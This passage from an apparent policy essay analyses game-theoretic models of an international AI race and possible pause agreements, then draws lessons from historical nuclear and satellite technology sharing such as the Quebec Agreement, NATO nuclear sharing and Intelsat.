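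Many people think restraint is hopeless because they see the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think it is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a mutual race is worth 1. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. (Their printed table swaps the last two numbers, which doesn't fit their explanation.)

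If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, then holding back is worth 10p to it and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). Holding back is better once p is above 1/9, or about 11%, so inspections wouldn't need to be perfect. But the result depends heavily on the 2, which is the value of racing while the rival holds back. A state that put this value at 12 would be back in the prisoner's dilemma and would race however much it trusted its rival. Katzke and Futerman put the value so low because a lone racer still risks war, loss of control and a seizure of power at home.

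*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a May 2026 preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, calculates how bad a loss of control has to look before self-interest favours a pause. In its model, two states each choose between pausing and racing, and a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI. A safe win is worth 1 and losing control does harm C. If the winner keeps control, the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage over the loser.

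For two equally capable states, and fairly little uncertainty about the technology, the formulas give these results:

| Winner's advantage (W) | Both race if C is | Both can pause, if each trusts the other, when C is | Both pause whatever the other does if C is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
| 0.7 | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | Above 5.9 |
| 0.4 | Below 0.04 | 0.04 to 2.9 | Above 2.9 |

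Credible sharing would lower W, because the loser would get more of the benefits. When the winner takes everything (W = 1), two states that trust each other will pause only if they think losing control is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If the loser keeps 30% of the value of a safe win, that threshold falls to 0.8. More uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence also lowers the threshold. When W is 1, doubling the uncertainty lowers it from 1.6 to about 0.8.

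In this model, sharing that narrows the gap between two countries can make a pause easier to agree on. If one state leads by 0.2, the other will keep racing until C reaches about 3.6, even if the leader pauses. If neither leads, that threshold falls to 1.6. In the older race model, however, narrowing the gap makes both sides less careful. If the United States wanted to help a rival catch up, it would be wise to settle the terms of the pause first.

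In these formulas, a state that "pauses" can still win the race, and if it does, it wins safely. The result is therefore stronger support for waiting until development is safe than for giving up superintelligence permanently.

Roussel and colleagues list several other assumptions that could change their answer. They expect a pause to be harder to sustain with more states. A state that loses the race might still build its own superintelligence, so the danger wouldn't end with the first winner. The two governments might also disagree about C, and a president facing an election in two years might care more about the next few months than about a catastrophe in ten years. Uncertainty about who is ahead, though, could make a pause easier.

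They argue that governments increasingly recognise the danger, citing expert warnings, the 2023 Bletchley summit on AI safety, and the safety institutes several countries have since set up. These show concern, but a government can fund a safety institute and still want to win the race. Trump's remark suggests that at least one important leader still puts W close to 1.

### Agreed limits and shared benefits

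Sharing can reduce only the danger that comes from haste. In Armstrong's model, a team that isn't hurrying can choose a safety level of 1, which guarantees success. If nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe, that option doesn't exist, and a patient developer could lose control as easily as a hasty one. Even a joint project that ended the race would face this problem. Scher and colleagues therefore reject joint development, along with the other alternatives they consider. They want governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence until researchers know how to control it, which might take decades.

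The draft agreement would start with the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and require approval for those above 10²². The 10²⁴ limit is strict, since DeepSeek had already used about four times that much computing to train its R1 model. Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. People could keep using existing AI systems.

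This would prevent any one country from controlling superintelligence by ensuring that nobody had it. Scher and colleagues admit that the United States would give up its lead, that inspections could expose secrets, and that the political will doesn't exist yet. The agreement would also concentrate power, because its executive council would begin with only two members, the United States and China, and they would decide what everyone else may build.

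Shared benefits could make such an agreement easier to accept. Scher and colleagues suggest offering countries that join greater security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. A country without its own data centre could then use existing models in its hospitals. In Katzke and Futerman's terms, these benefits raise the value of mutual restraint. If mutual restraint were worth only 3 to each state, each would need to be at least 50% sure that the other would hold back before doing so itself. If shared benefits raised that value to 5, each would need to be only 25% sure.

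The benefits will keep countries in the agreement only if a country that cheats loses them. But after June 2026, governments will not want to depend on benefits that Washington can withdraw overnight. Members could meet both needs by cutting off a country only after jointly finding that it broke the rules, and by keeping some of the data centres outside the United States and China.

The form of the benefits matters too. Barnett warns that if chips spread to too many hidden or unmonitored places, governments may lose the ability to enforce a limit. Giving every member its own chips, with no inspections, would therefore undermine the agreement the chips were meant to support. Access to approved models in monitored data centres would avoid this, as long as inspectors could tell ordinary use from secret training. If they couldn't, Barnett thinks states might have to switch the chips off and let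 rivals verify that they were off, which would leave no benefits to share.

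## What nuclear and space technology sharing showed

Governments have already tried most of these arrangements with other technologies. They have pooled research, cut off partners, stationed weapons abroad but kept them locked, and jointly owned a satellite network.

| Case | What one side shared or offered | Terms | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anglo-American bomb project, 1943–46 | Research on the atomic bomb | Neither would use it without the other's consent | The US cut Britain off, and Britain built its own bomb |
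| Anglo-American exchange since 1958 | Weapons data, materials and equipment | A formal agreement under American law | It has lasted, but Britain depends on it |
| Civil nuclear aid since the 1950s | Reactors, fuel and training | Peaceful use only | Scholars disagree on whether it spread the bomb |
| NATO nuclear sharing | Bombs on allied soil | The US keeps control of them | Hosts can't use them alone |
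| Nuclear safety devices | Ways to prevent unauthorised use | Decided case by case | The US helped some rivals and refused others |
| Reagan's missile defence offer | A future shield against missiles | A promise | Gorbachev didn't believe it |
| Intelsat | Satellites, technical data and profits | Votes weighted by use | It worked for decades, then went private |

### Britain's partnership with the United States

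In 1941 British scientists drew up a detailed plan for a uranium bomb, and President Roosevelt proposed a joint project. The British showed little interest because they thought they were ahead, according to Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*. Lord Cherwell, Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, had warned him that whoever owned a uranium enrichment plant could dictate terms to everyone else. Cherwell said that however much he trusted his neighbour, he did not want to be at its mercy. A year later, Britain lacked the steel and skilled workers for even a pilot plant, and the Americans were reluctant to let British scientists into their much larger project. A middle power with good AI researchers today might also get better terms by negotiating early.

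Roosevelt and Churchill signed the *Quebec Agreement* on 19 August 1943. The United States and Britain agreed never to use the atomic bomb against each other, and not to use it against anyone else or tell third parties about it without each other's consent. A committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would set the programme and divide scarce materials. Scientists in the same field would exchange information freely, but sharing the know-how for large plants would require special arrangements. In return, Britain let the president decide what commercial benefits it would get after the war.

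On paper, the consent clause gave Britain a veto over the use of the atomic bomb. Britain formally consented to the bomb's use against Japan in July 1945, as Hymans describes in *Britain and Hiroshima* (2009), so it is unknown whether a refusal would have stopped the Americans.

In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill had also promised each other full collaboration after the war, "unless and until terminated by joint agreement" (*The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*, 1944). Brown reports that Roosevelt never told anyone in his government about this promise, and after his death it had no effect.

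His successor, Harry Truman, signed a vaguer statement in November 1945 with Clement Attlee, the new British prime minister, and Canada's Mackenzie King, calling for "full and effective cooperation". Arneson's State Department memo, *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, describes the quarrel that followed. Attlee argued that Britain had given up its own wartime projects and was entitled to American help with its new one. Truman replied that he had agreed to share only basic science, and that nobody had told him the phrase covered designs for a plutonium plant.

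In August 1946 Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, usually called the McMahon Act. Under the act, sharing restricted atomic information, even for civilian use, could carry the death penalty. The bill had originally allowed some exchange with other countries, but news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada strengthened those who wanted secrecy.

The secrecy of the Quebec Agreement also hurt Britain. When the administration had to tell a new congressional committee about the agreement in 1947, the consent clause was an embarrassment. Better congressional oversight therefore made sharing with an ally harder. An American president who promises allies a vote over AI today could face the same trouble if Congress learns of the promise only later.

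Britain gave up its best leverage over the United States for technical cooperation that the Americans could still limit. From July 1946 the two countries split new uranium ore equally, and Britain piled up far more than it needed while the American programme ran short, which gave Britain something to bargain with. In January 1948 a new arrangement gave the United States most of the ore and replaced the Quebec Agreement, including Britain's veto. In return, Britain got technical exchange in nine areas, but Arneson admits that the Americans interpreted this more narrowly than the British wanted.

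The case also supports concerns about leaks. Klaus Fuchs, a scientist who had worked on the American bomb with the British team, passed secrets about the bomb to the Soviet Union. So did Donald Maclean, who handled atomic affairs at the British embassy in Washington. Fuchs's exposure in February 1950 ended what little chance remained of a joint programme. But he had already passed on secrets before the United States cut Britain off in 1946, and the cutoff couldn't undo that.

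### Would Britain have built a bomb anyway?

Britain formally decided to build its own bomb in January 1947, five months after the McMahon Act, which is usually said to have forced the decision. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, said that Britain could not accept an American monopoly. *What's the Context?* (2022), by Britain's government historians, quotes an earlier historian's judgement that Britain had to make its own deterrent if it wanted to be sure of having one.

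Britain was already pursuing a bomb before Congress passed the act, which doesn't quite fit this story. It decided to seek one in 1941, before the United States committed to building one. It began planning for plutonium production in September 1945, and in November Churchill told Parliament he took it as agreed that Britain should make atomic bombs. By April 1946 the government had announced large reactors for making plutonium.

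Exclusion from American help removed the alternatives to the British programme, though it probably didn't create the programme. When Churchill returned to office in 1951, he thought Britain might have "the art rather than the article", meaning the knowledge to make bombs without necessarily making them. Cherwell didn't want to rely on the Americans, so he talked Churchill out of it. If Britain had been able to count on American help, a smaller programme would have been easier to defend.

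The cut-off also led to secret decision-making inside Britain. Attlee's government could not afford the programme, and the ministers responsible for spending weren't at the meeting that approved it. Parliament did not learn of the programme until May 1948. A country that loses access to American AI might likewise start an expensive project that a few ministers control in secret.

Britain tested its first atomic bomb in October 1952, but the United States tested a far more powerful thermonuclear device a month later. In 1954 Britain decided to build a hydrogen bomb, partly to deter the Soviet Union and partly to restrain the United States. Its tests in the Pacific in 1957 and 1958 showed that it could, and the British Academy dates the change in American policy to those tests.

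Brown attaches more importance to Sputnik, the satellite that the Soviet Union launched in October 1957. It made the Americans feel vulnerable, and Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, took the opportunity to propose that the two countries pool their efforts. The two explanations are compatible, since Washington could have wanted a partner because of Sputnik and chosen Britain because of the tests. When Congress relaxed the law in 1958, it allowed the president to share weapon designs only with countries that had already made substantial progress on their own. Canada, which had helped with the wartime project but built no bomb, did not qualify.

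The resulting Mutual Defense Agreement still covers materials, equipment and classified information. The U.S. Department of Energy's *The U.S.-U.K. Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024) calls it the most comprehensive agreement of its kind that the United States has with any country. The two governments have amended it ten times, and in July 2024 they removed the end date for transfers of nuclear materials and equipment, according to IPFM's *The United States and the United Kingdom amend the Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024). The agreement has a basis in American law, whereas the promise of 1944 depended on the two leaders who made it.

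Even so, *The Shifting Dynamics of UK-US Nuclear Weapons Cooperation* (2024) finds that cooperation has gone up and down. As late as 1987, the British defence secretary received a memo expressing concern about growing dependence on the United States. For middle powers considering an AI project, the British case is encouraging about formal agreements, but Britain got reliable access only after spending twelve years showing that it could manage without that access.

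### Who gives up the bomb first

While Britain was asking for a share, the United States was proposing to put the most dangerous nuclear work under international control. The Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946 proposed an international authority that would own uranium mines and the plants that could make bomb material. The authority would spread its plants among several countries. If one country seized the plants on its soil, the others would have warning and could use the plants on their own soil to respond.

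Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman chose to present the plan at the United Nations in June 1946, added automatic punishment for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could escape by using its veto. The Soviet Union, which expected to lose most votes at the UN, saw the veto as its main protection there.

The two sides also disagreed about the order of events:

| Step | American proposal | Soviet proposal |
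|---|---|---|
| First | Set up the international authority, with inspections | Ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones |
| Then | The US stops making bombs and scraps its stock | Work out how to check compliance |
| Security Council veto | Can't protect a violator | Stays in force |

Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its mines and factories to inspectors while the United States still had the only bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was secretly building some. Each plan protected the country that proposed it during the dangerous transition. Even after the American plan was fully carried out, American scientists would have known how to build a bomb, and Soviet scientists might not have.

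It is unclear whether a better sequence would have worked. Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and he might have rejected any plan that stopped it. The UN's atomic commission approved the American plan in December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet agreement. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949.

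The talks also made sharing with Britain harder. American officials told the British that a new bilateral agreement might have to be registered with the UN, which could disrupt the negotiations there. Britain was therefore waiting for a worldwide arrangement, which was never reached.

Rendall and colleagues note that plans for an international monopoly on advanced AI face some of the same obstacles. If China had to open its data centres before the United States gave up any of its lead, it could raise the same objection the Soviet Union did. The small, reversible steps that Justen proposes would help here.

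### Did civil nuclear aid spread the bomb?

In his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States help other countries use nuclear energy for power, medicine and research if they promised not to make weapons with it. The bargain resembles current proposals to give countries AI for hospitals and schools in return for safety commitments.

Sharing nuclear technology can go wrong, as it did with India. Canada supplied India with a research reactor, and the United States supplied heavy water for it, both for peaceful purposes. India used plutonium from the reactor in its first nuclear test, in 1974.

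It is harder to say whether India was typical. In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann studied more than 2,000 civil nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries receiving peaceful aid were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed at them, especially if they also faced a security threat. Even training scientists seemed to raise the risk. Fuhrmann argues that aid gives a country skills and equipment, which make a bomb seem cheaper to build when its leaders later become frightened.

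In *Importing the Bomb* (2009), Matthew Kroenig found that countries that received "sensitive" nuclear assistance were more likely to get the bomb, but he did not find the same effect for ordinary civil aid. Sensitive assistance means help with designing a bomb, supplies of bomb-grade material, or help with plants that can make that material. Leading examples are France's help to Israel and China's help to Pakistan.

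If Kroenig's finding holds for AI, a leading state can share ordinary uses fairly safely as long as it guards the means of building the dangerous ones. If Fuhrmann's finding holds instead, sharing ordinary uses also brings other countries closer to a frontier programme.

The main problem for both is selection, because countries did not receive aid at random. A government that secretly wants a bomb has an extra reason to ask for a reactor. Suppose that 10 countries out of 100 want a bomb, and that 8 of those 10 get civil aid, compared with 30 of the other 90. Half of the countries that want a bomb start a weapons programme, with or without aid, and none of the others do. Then 4 of the 38 countries with aid start one, or 10.5%, compared with 1 of the 62 without aid, or 1.6%. Aid appears to make a programme more than six times as likely even though it has no effect.

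Researchers can adjust for measurable factors such as wealth and rivalries, but a leader's secret intentions are hard to measure. Only ten countries have ever built nuclear weapons, so there are also few cases to study. Alexander Montgomery and Scott Sagan, in *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation* (2009), warned that results in this field can depend heavily on how researchers define and date a weapons programme.

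A large relative increase in risk can still be small in absolute terms. If a country has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of starting a programme and aid triples it, the chance over 30 years rises from about 3% to about 9%. A supplier might accept that increase for a friendly country but not for a hostile one.

Nicholas Miller, in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), argues that civil nuclear programmes also create obstacles to building nuclear weapons, because they attract foreign attention, which makes a secret weapons programme easier to detect, and give the country more to lose from sanctions. In the 1970s, the United States used South Korea's and Taiwan's dependence on American support to press both to give up work that could have led to weapons.

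This is the best historical support for Justen's idea of trading access for commitments. But the United States could threaten South Korea partly because it also defended the country. A supplier has much less influence over a country that can get the same technology elsewhere, as many countries now can with open AI models.

### Bombs that the host can't use alone

Since the 1950s the United States has stationed nuclear bombs with NATO allies. By outside estimates, about 100 are now in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey. Allied pilots would deliver some of them, and an ally can refuse to let its aircraft take part, but American troops guard the bombs and the American president has to authorise their use.

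Physical control was loose at first. In 1960 members of Congress visiting Europe were alarmed to find American bombs on allied aircraft with little protecting them. Two years later President Kennedy ordered permissive action links installed, electronic locks that keep a weapon from working without a code. A sealed AI model in an ally's data centre would work on the same principle if the developer kept the key.

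NATO's nuclear sharing arrangement reassured allies without giving each its own arsenal. West Germany had the industry to make a bomb and never did, but American troops and the promise to defend West Germany probably mattered at least as much as the shared bombs. France wanted a weapon that Washington didn't control, and it tested its own in 1960.

NATO's nuclear sharing doesn't show that access to technology that the United States can lock would let allies check American power. Germany could not use the American bombs to resist a US president, or to defend itself if the president decided not to defend Europe. An AI model with a similar lock would be more useful, because an ally could use it every day until the United States locked it.

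### Helping a rival avoid accidents

The United States had a selfish reason to help the Soviet Union put the same electronic locks on its weapons, because if a Soviet officer fired a missile without orders, Americans would die. The United States did share information about the locks with Moscow, and Rendall and colleagues cite this as a precedent for sharing AI safety methods.

The United States was less helpful to other countries. It decided against giving the technology to China in the 1990s and to Pakistan after 2001, although it helped Pakistan with other kinds of nuclear security. Jeffrey Ding's *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) attributes such differences partly to the technology itself. A government can describe a simple safety device in general terms and let the rival build its own. A more complex device requires long contact between engineers, who may reveal how their weapons work.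 The recipient may also suspect that the device contains a hidden off switch.

Washington and Beijing have discussed exchanging accident warnings and general testing methods, which are like the simple device. Other AI safety work is like the complex one, because it requires access to weights and training methods that a rival could use to catch up.

### An offer that Gorbachev didn't believe

In 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to build a shield against nuclear missiles. The Soviet Union worried that a protected United States could attack without fear of retaliation. Reagan responded by offering to share the shield once it worked, and he repeated the offer to Mikhail Gorbachev when they met at Reykjavik in October 1986.

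Gorbachev said he couldn't take Reagan's offer to share the missile shield seriously, since the United States wouldn't even sell his country dairy equipment. He also had reason to doubt the offer because the shield didn't exist yet, a later president could break the promise, and by then the Soviet Union might be too weak to object. The two leaders left Reykjavik without an agreement, largely because Reagan refused to confine the programme to the laboratory.

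Reagan seems to have meant what he said, which makes the case more discouraging, because Gorbachev still had no way to check his sincerity or hold the United States to the offer. An American promise to share superintelligence with China would have the same problem while Washington refuses to sell China its best chips. Sharing something useful now would be better evidence of American intentions than a larger promise about the future. Despite the failure at Reykjavik, the two leaders signed a treaty in 1987 that eliminated a whole class of missiles, with inspections that let each side see what the other was doing.

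### Intelsat's votes

The most encouraging precedent for joint ownership is Intelsat, an international organisation that owned and ran a global satellite communications network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the United States could have built the network alone but chose partners, mainly because it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union in developing countries. It also wanted to stop the telephone company AT&T from building a private monopoly that served only rich countries.

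Congress created a private company, COMSAT, in 1962, and two years later the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed an interim agreement for a shared satellite system. Members paid for the system and received satellite service, a return on their investment and free access to its inventions and technical data. COMSAT managed the network and hired other companies to build the satellites.

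Votes depended on how much each country was expected to use the system. The United States began with 60.1%, and later members could hold at most 17% between them. Forethought says this guaranteed the United States at least 50.5%. (The figures don't quite fit, since 60.1% reduced by 17% is 49.9%.)

Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5% of the vote. Canada, Japan and Australia had 8.5% together, so at least one European country had to agree. After 60 days without agreement, the extra requirement for budgets, contracts and launches fell to 8.5%, which those three countries could provide, so Europe could only delay those decisions. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

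The allies accepted these terms partly because the United States promised to renegotiate. The permanent agreement of 1973 capped the American vote at 40% and ended COMSAT's role as manager after a transition. Intelsat had covered every inhabited continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. It went private in 2001, after competitors had appeared and the Cold War had ended.

MacAskill's plan for an AI project borrows Intelsat's American majority, its requirement of a larger majority for important decisions, and its approach of starting with a few countries and a temporary treaty. Intelsat shows that a dominant country can accept real limits on its power and later give up its majority. Intelsat also took only two years to set up, which matters if AI is moving quickly.

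But the United States gave up control when it had less reason to keep it. It had already chosen the type of satellite it wanted, and it expected its lead to shrink anyway. With AI, the first few years may permanently settle who is in charge, and an American lead could grow. Forethought accepts that the United States would then be less willing to trade its later influence for a quick agreement. A promise to renegotiate later also wouldn't reassure an ally that expected to be powerless by then.

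Armed forces also had their own satellites, so Intelsat's members never had to share the most sensitive part of the technology. The sensitive parts of a general-purpose AI model can't be separated as easily. Forethought suggests giving full technical access only to a small group of trusted founders. A commenter on the forum copy of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* doubts that a multinational project could stop the technology from spreading, and thinks this alone could be enough reason to reject such a project.

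### Where the analogy fails

When the United States stationed a nuclear bomb in Germany, it knew where the bomb was, and nobody there could use it to make more. Inspectors can also weigh uranium and count missiles. But a model's weights can be copied at almost no cost, and Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is hard to count. Chips are more like uranium because they are scarce, bulky and expensive, so this history is a better guide to sharing hardware than to sharing weights.

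Private companies also own frontier AI, whereas the US government owned the bomb. In 1946 Congress could end nuclear cooperation with Britain by controlling the government's own programme. Today Washington has to regulate companies that have foreign customers and shareholders and may resist a cut-off that costs them money. Even Intelsat depended more on government, because American agencies had developed much of the technology and controlled all the rockets.

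Unlike nuclear weapons, AI is also useful in daily life. When the McMahon Act ended American cooperation with Britain on atomic weapons, British hospitals kept running because they did not depend on it. Cutting off a country's access to AI could now disrupt its hospitals, banks and ministries overnight, which gives the supplier more leverage than the United States had over Britain. Daily use also makes a ban on AI harder to keep than a ban on nuclear weapons, because countries could give up bombs without losing tools they used in everyday work.

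These cases are mostly about sharing between governments. Nuclear weapons don't help a president rewrite tax law or search mail on a large scale, so courts and opposition parties didn't need their own to keep up with him. The closest precedent for sharing between branches is the McMahon Act, which required the new Atomic Energy Commission to keep a joint committee of Congress informed. The committee needed that legal right to know what the executive was doing with nuclear weapons, and it brought the first democratic scrutiny of American atomic policy.
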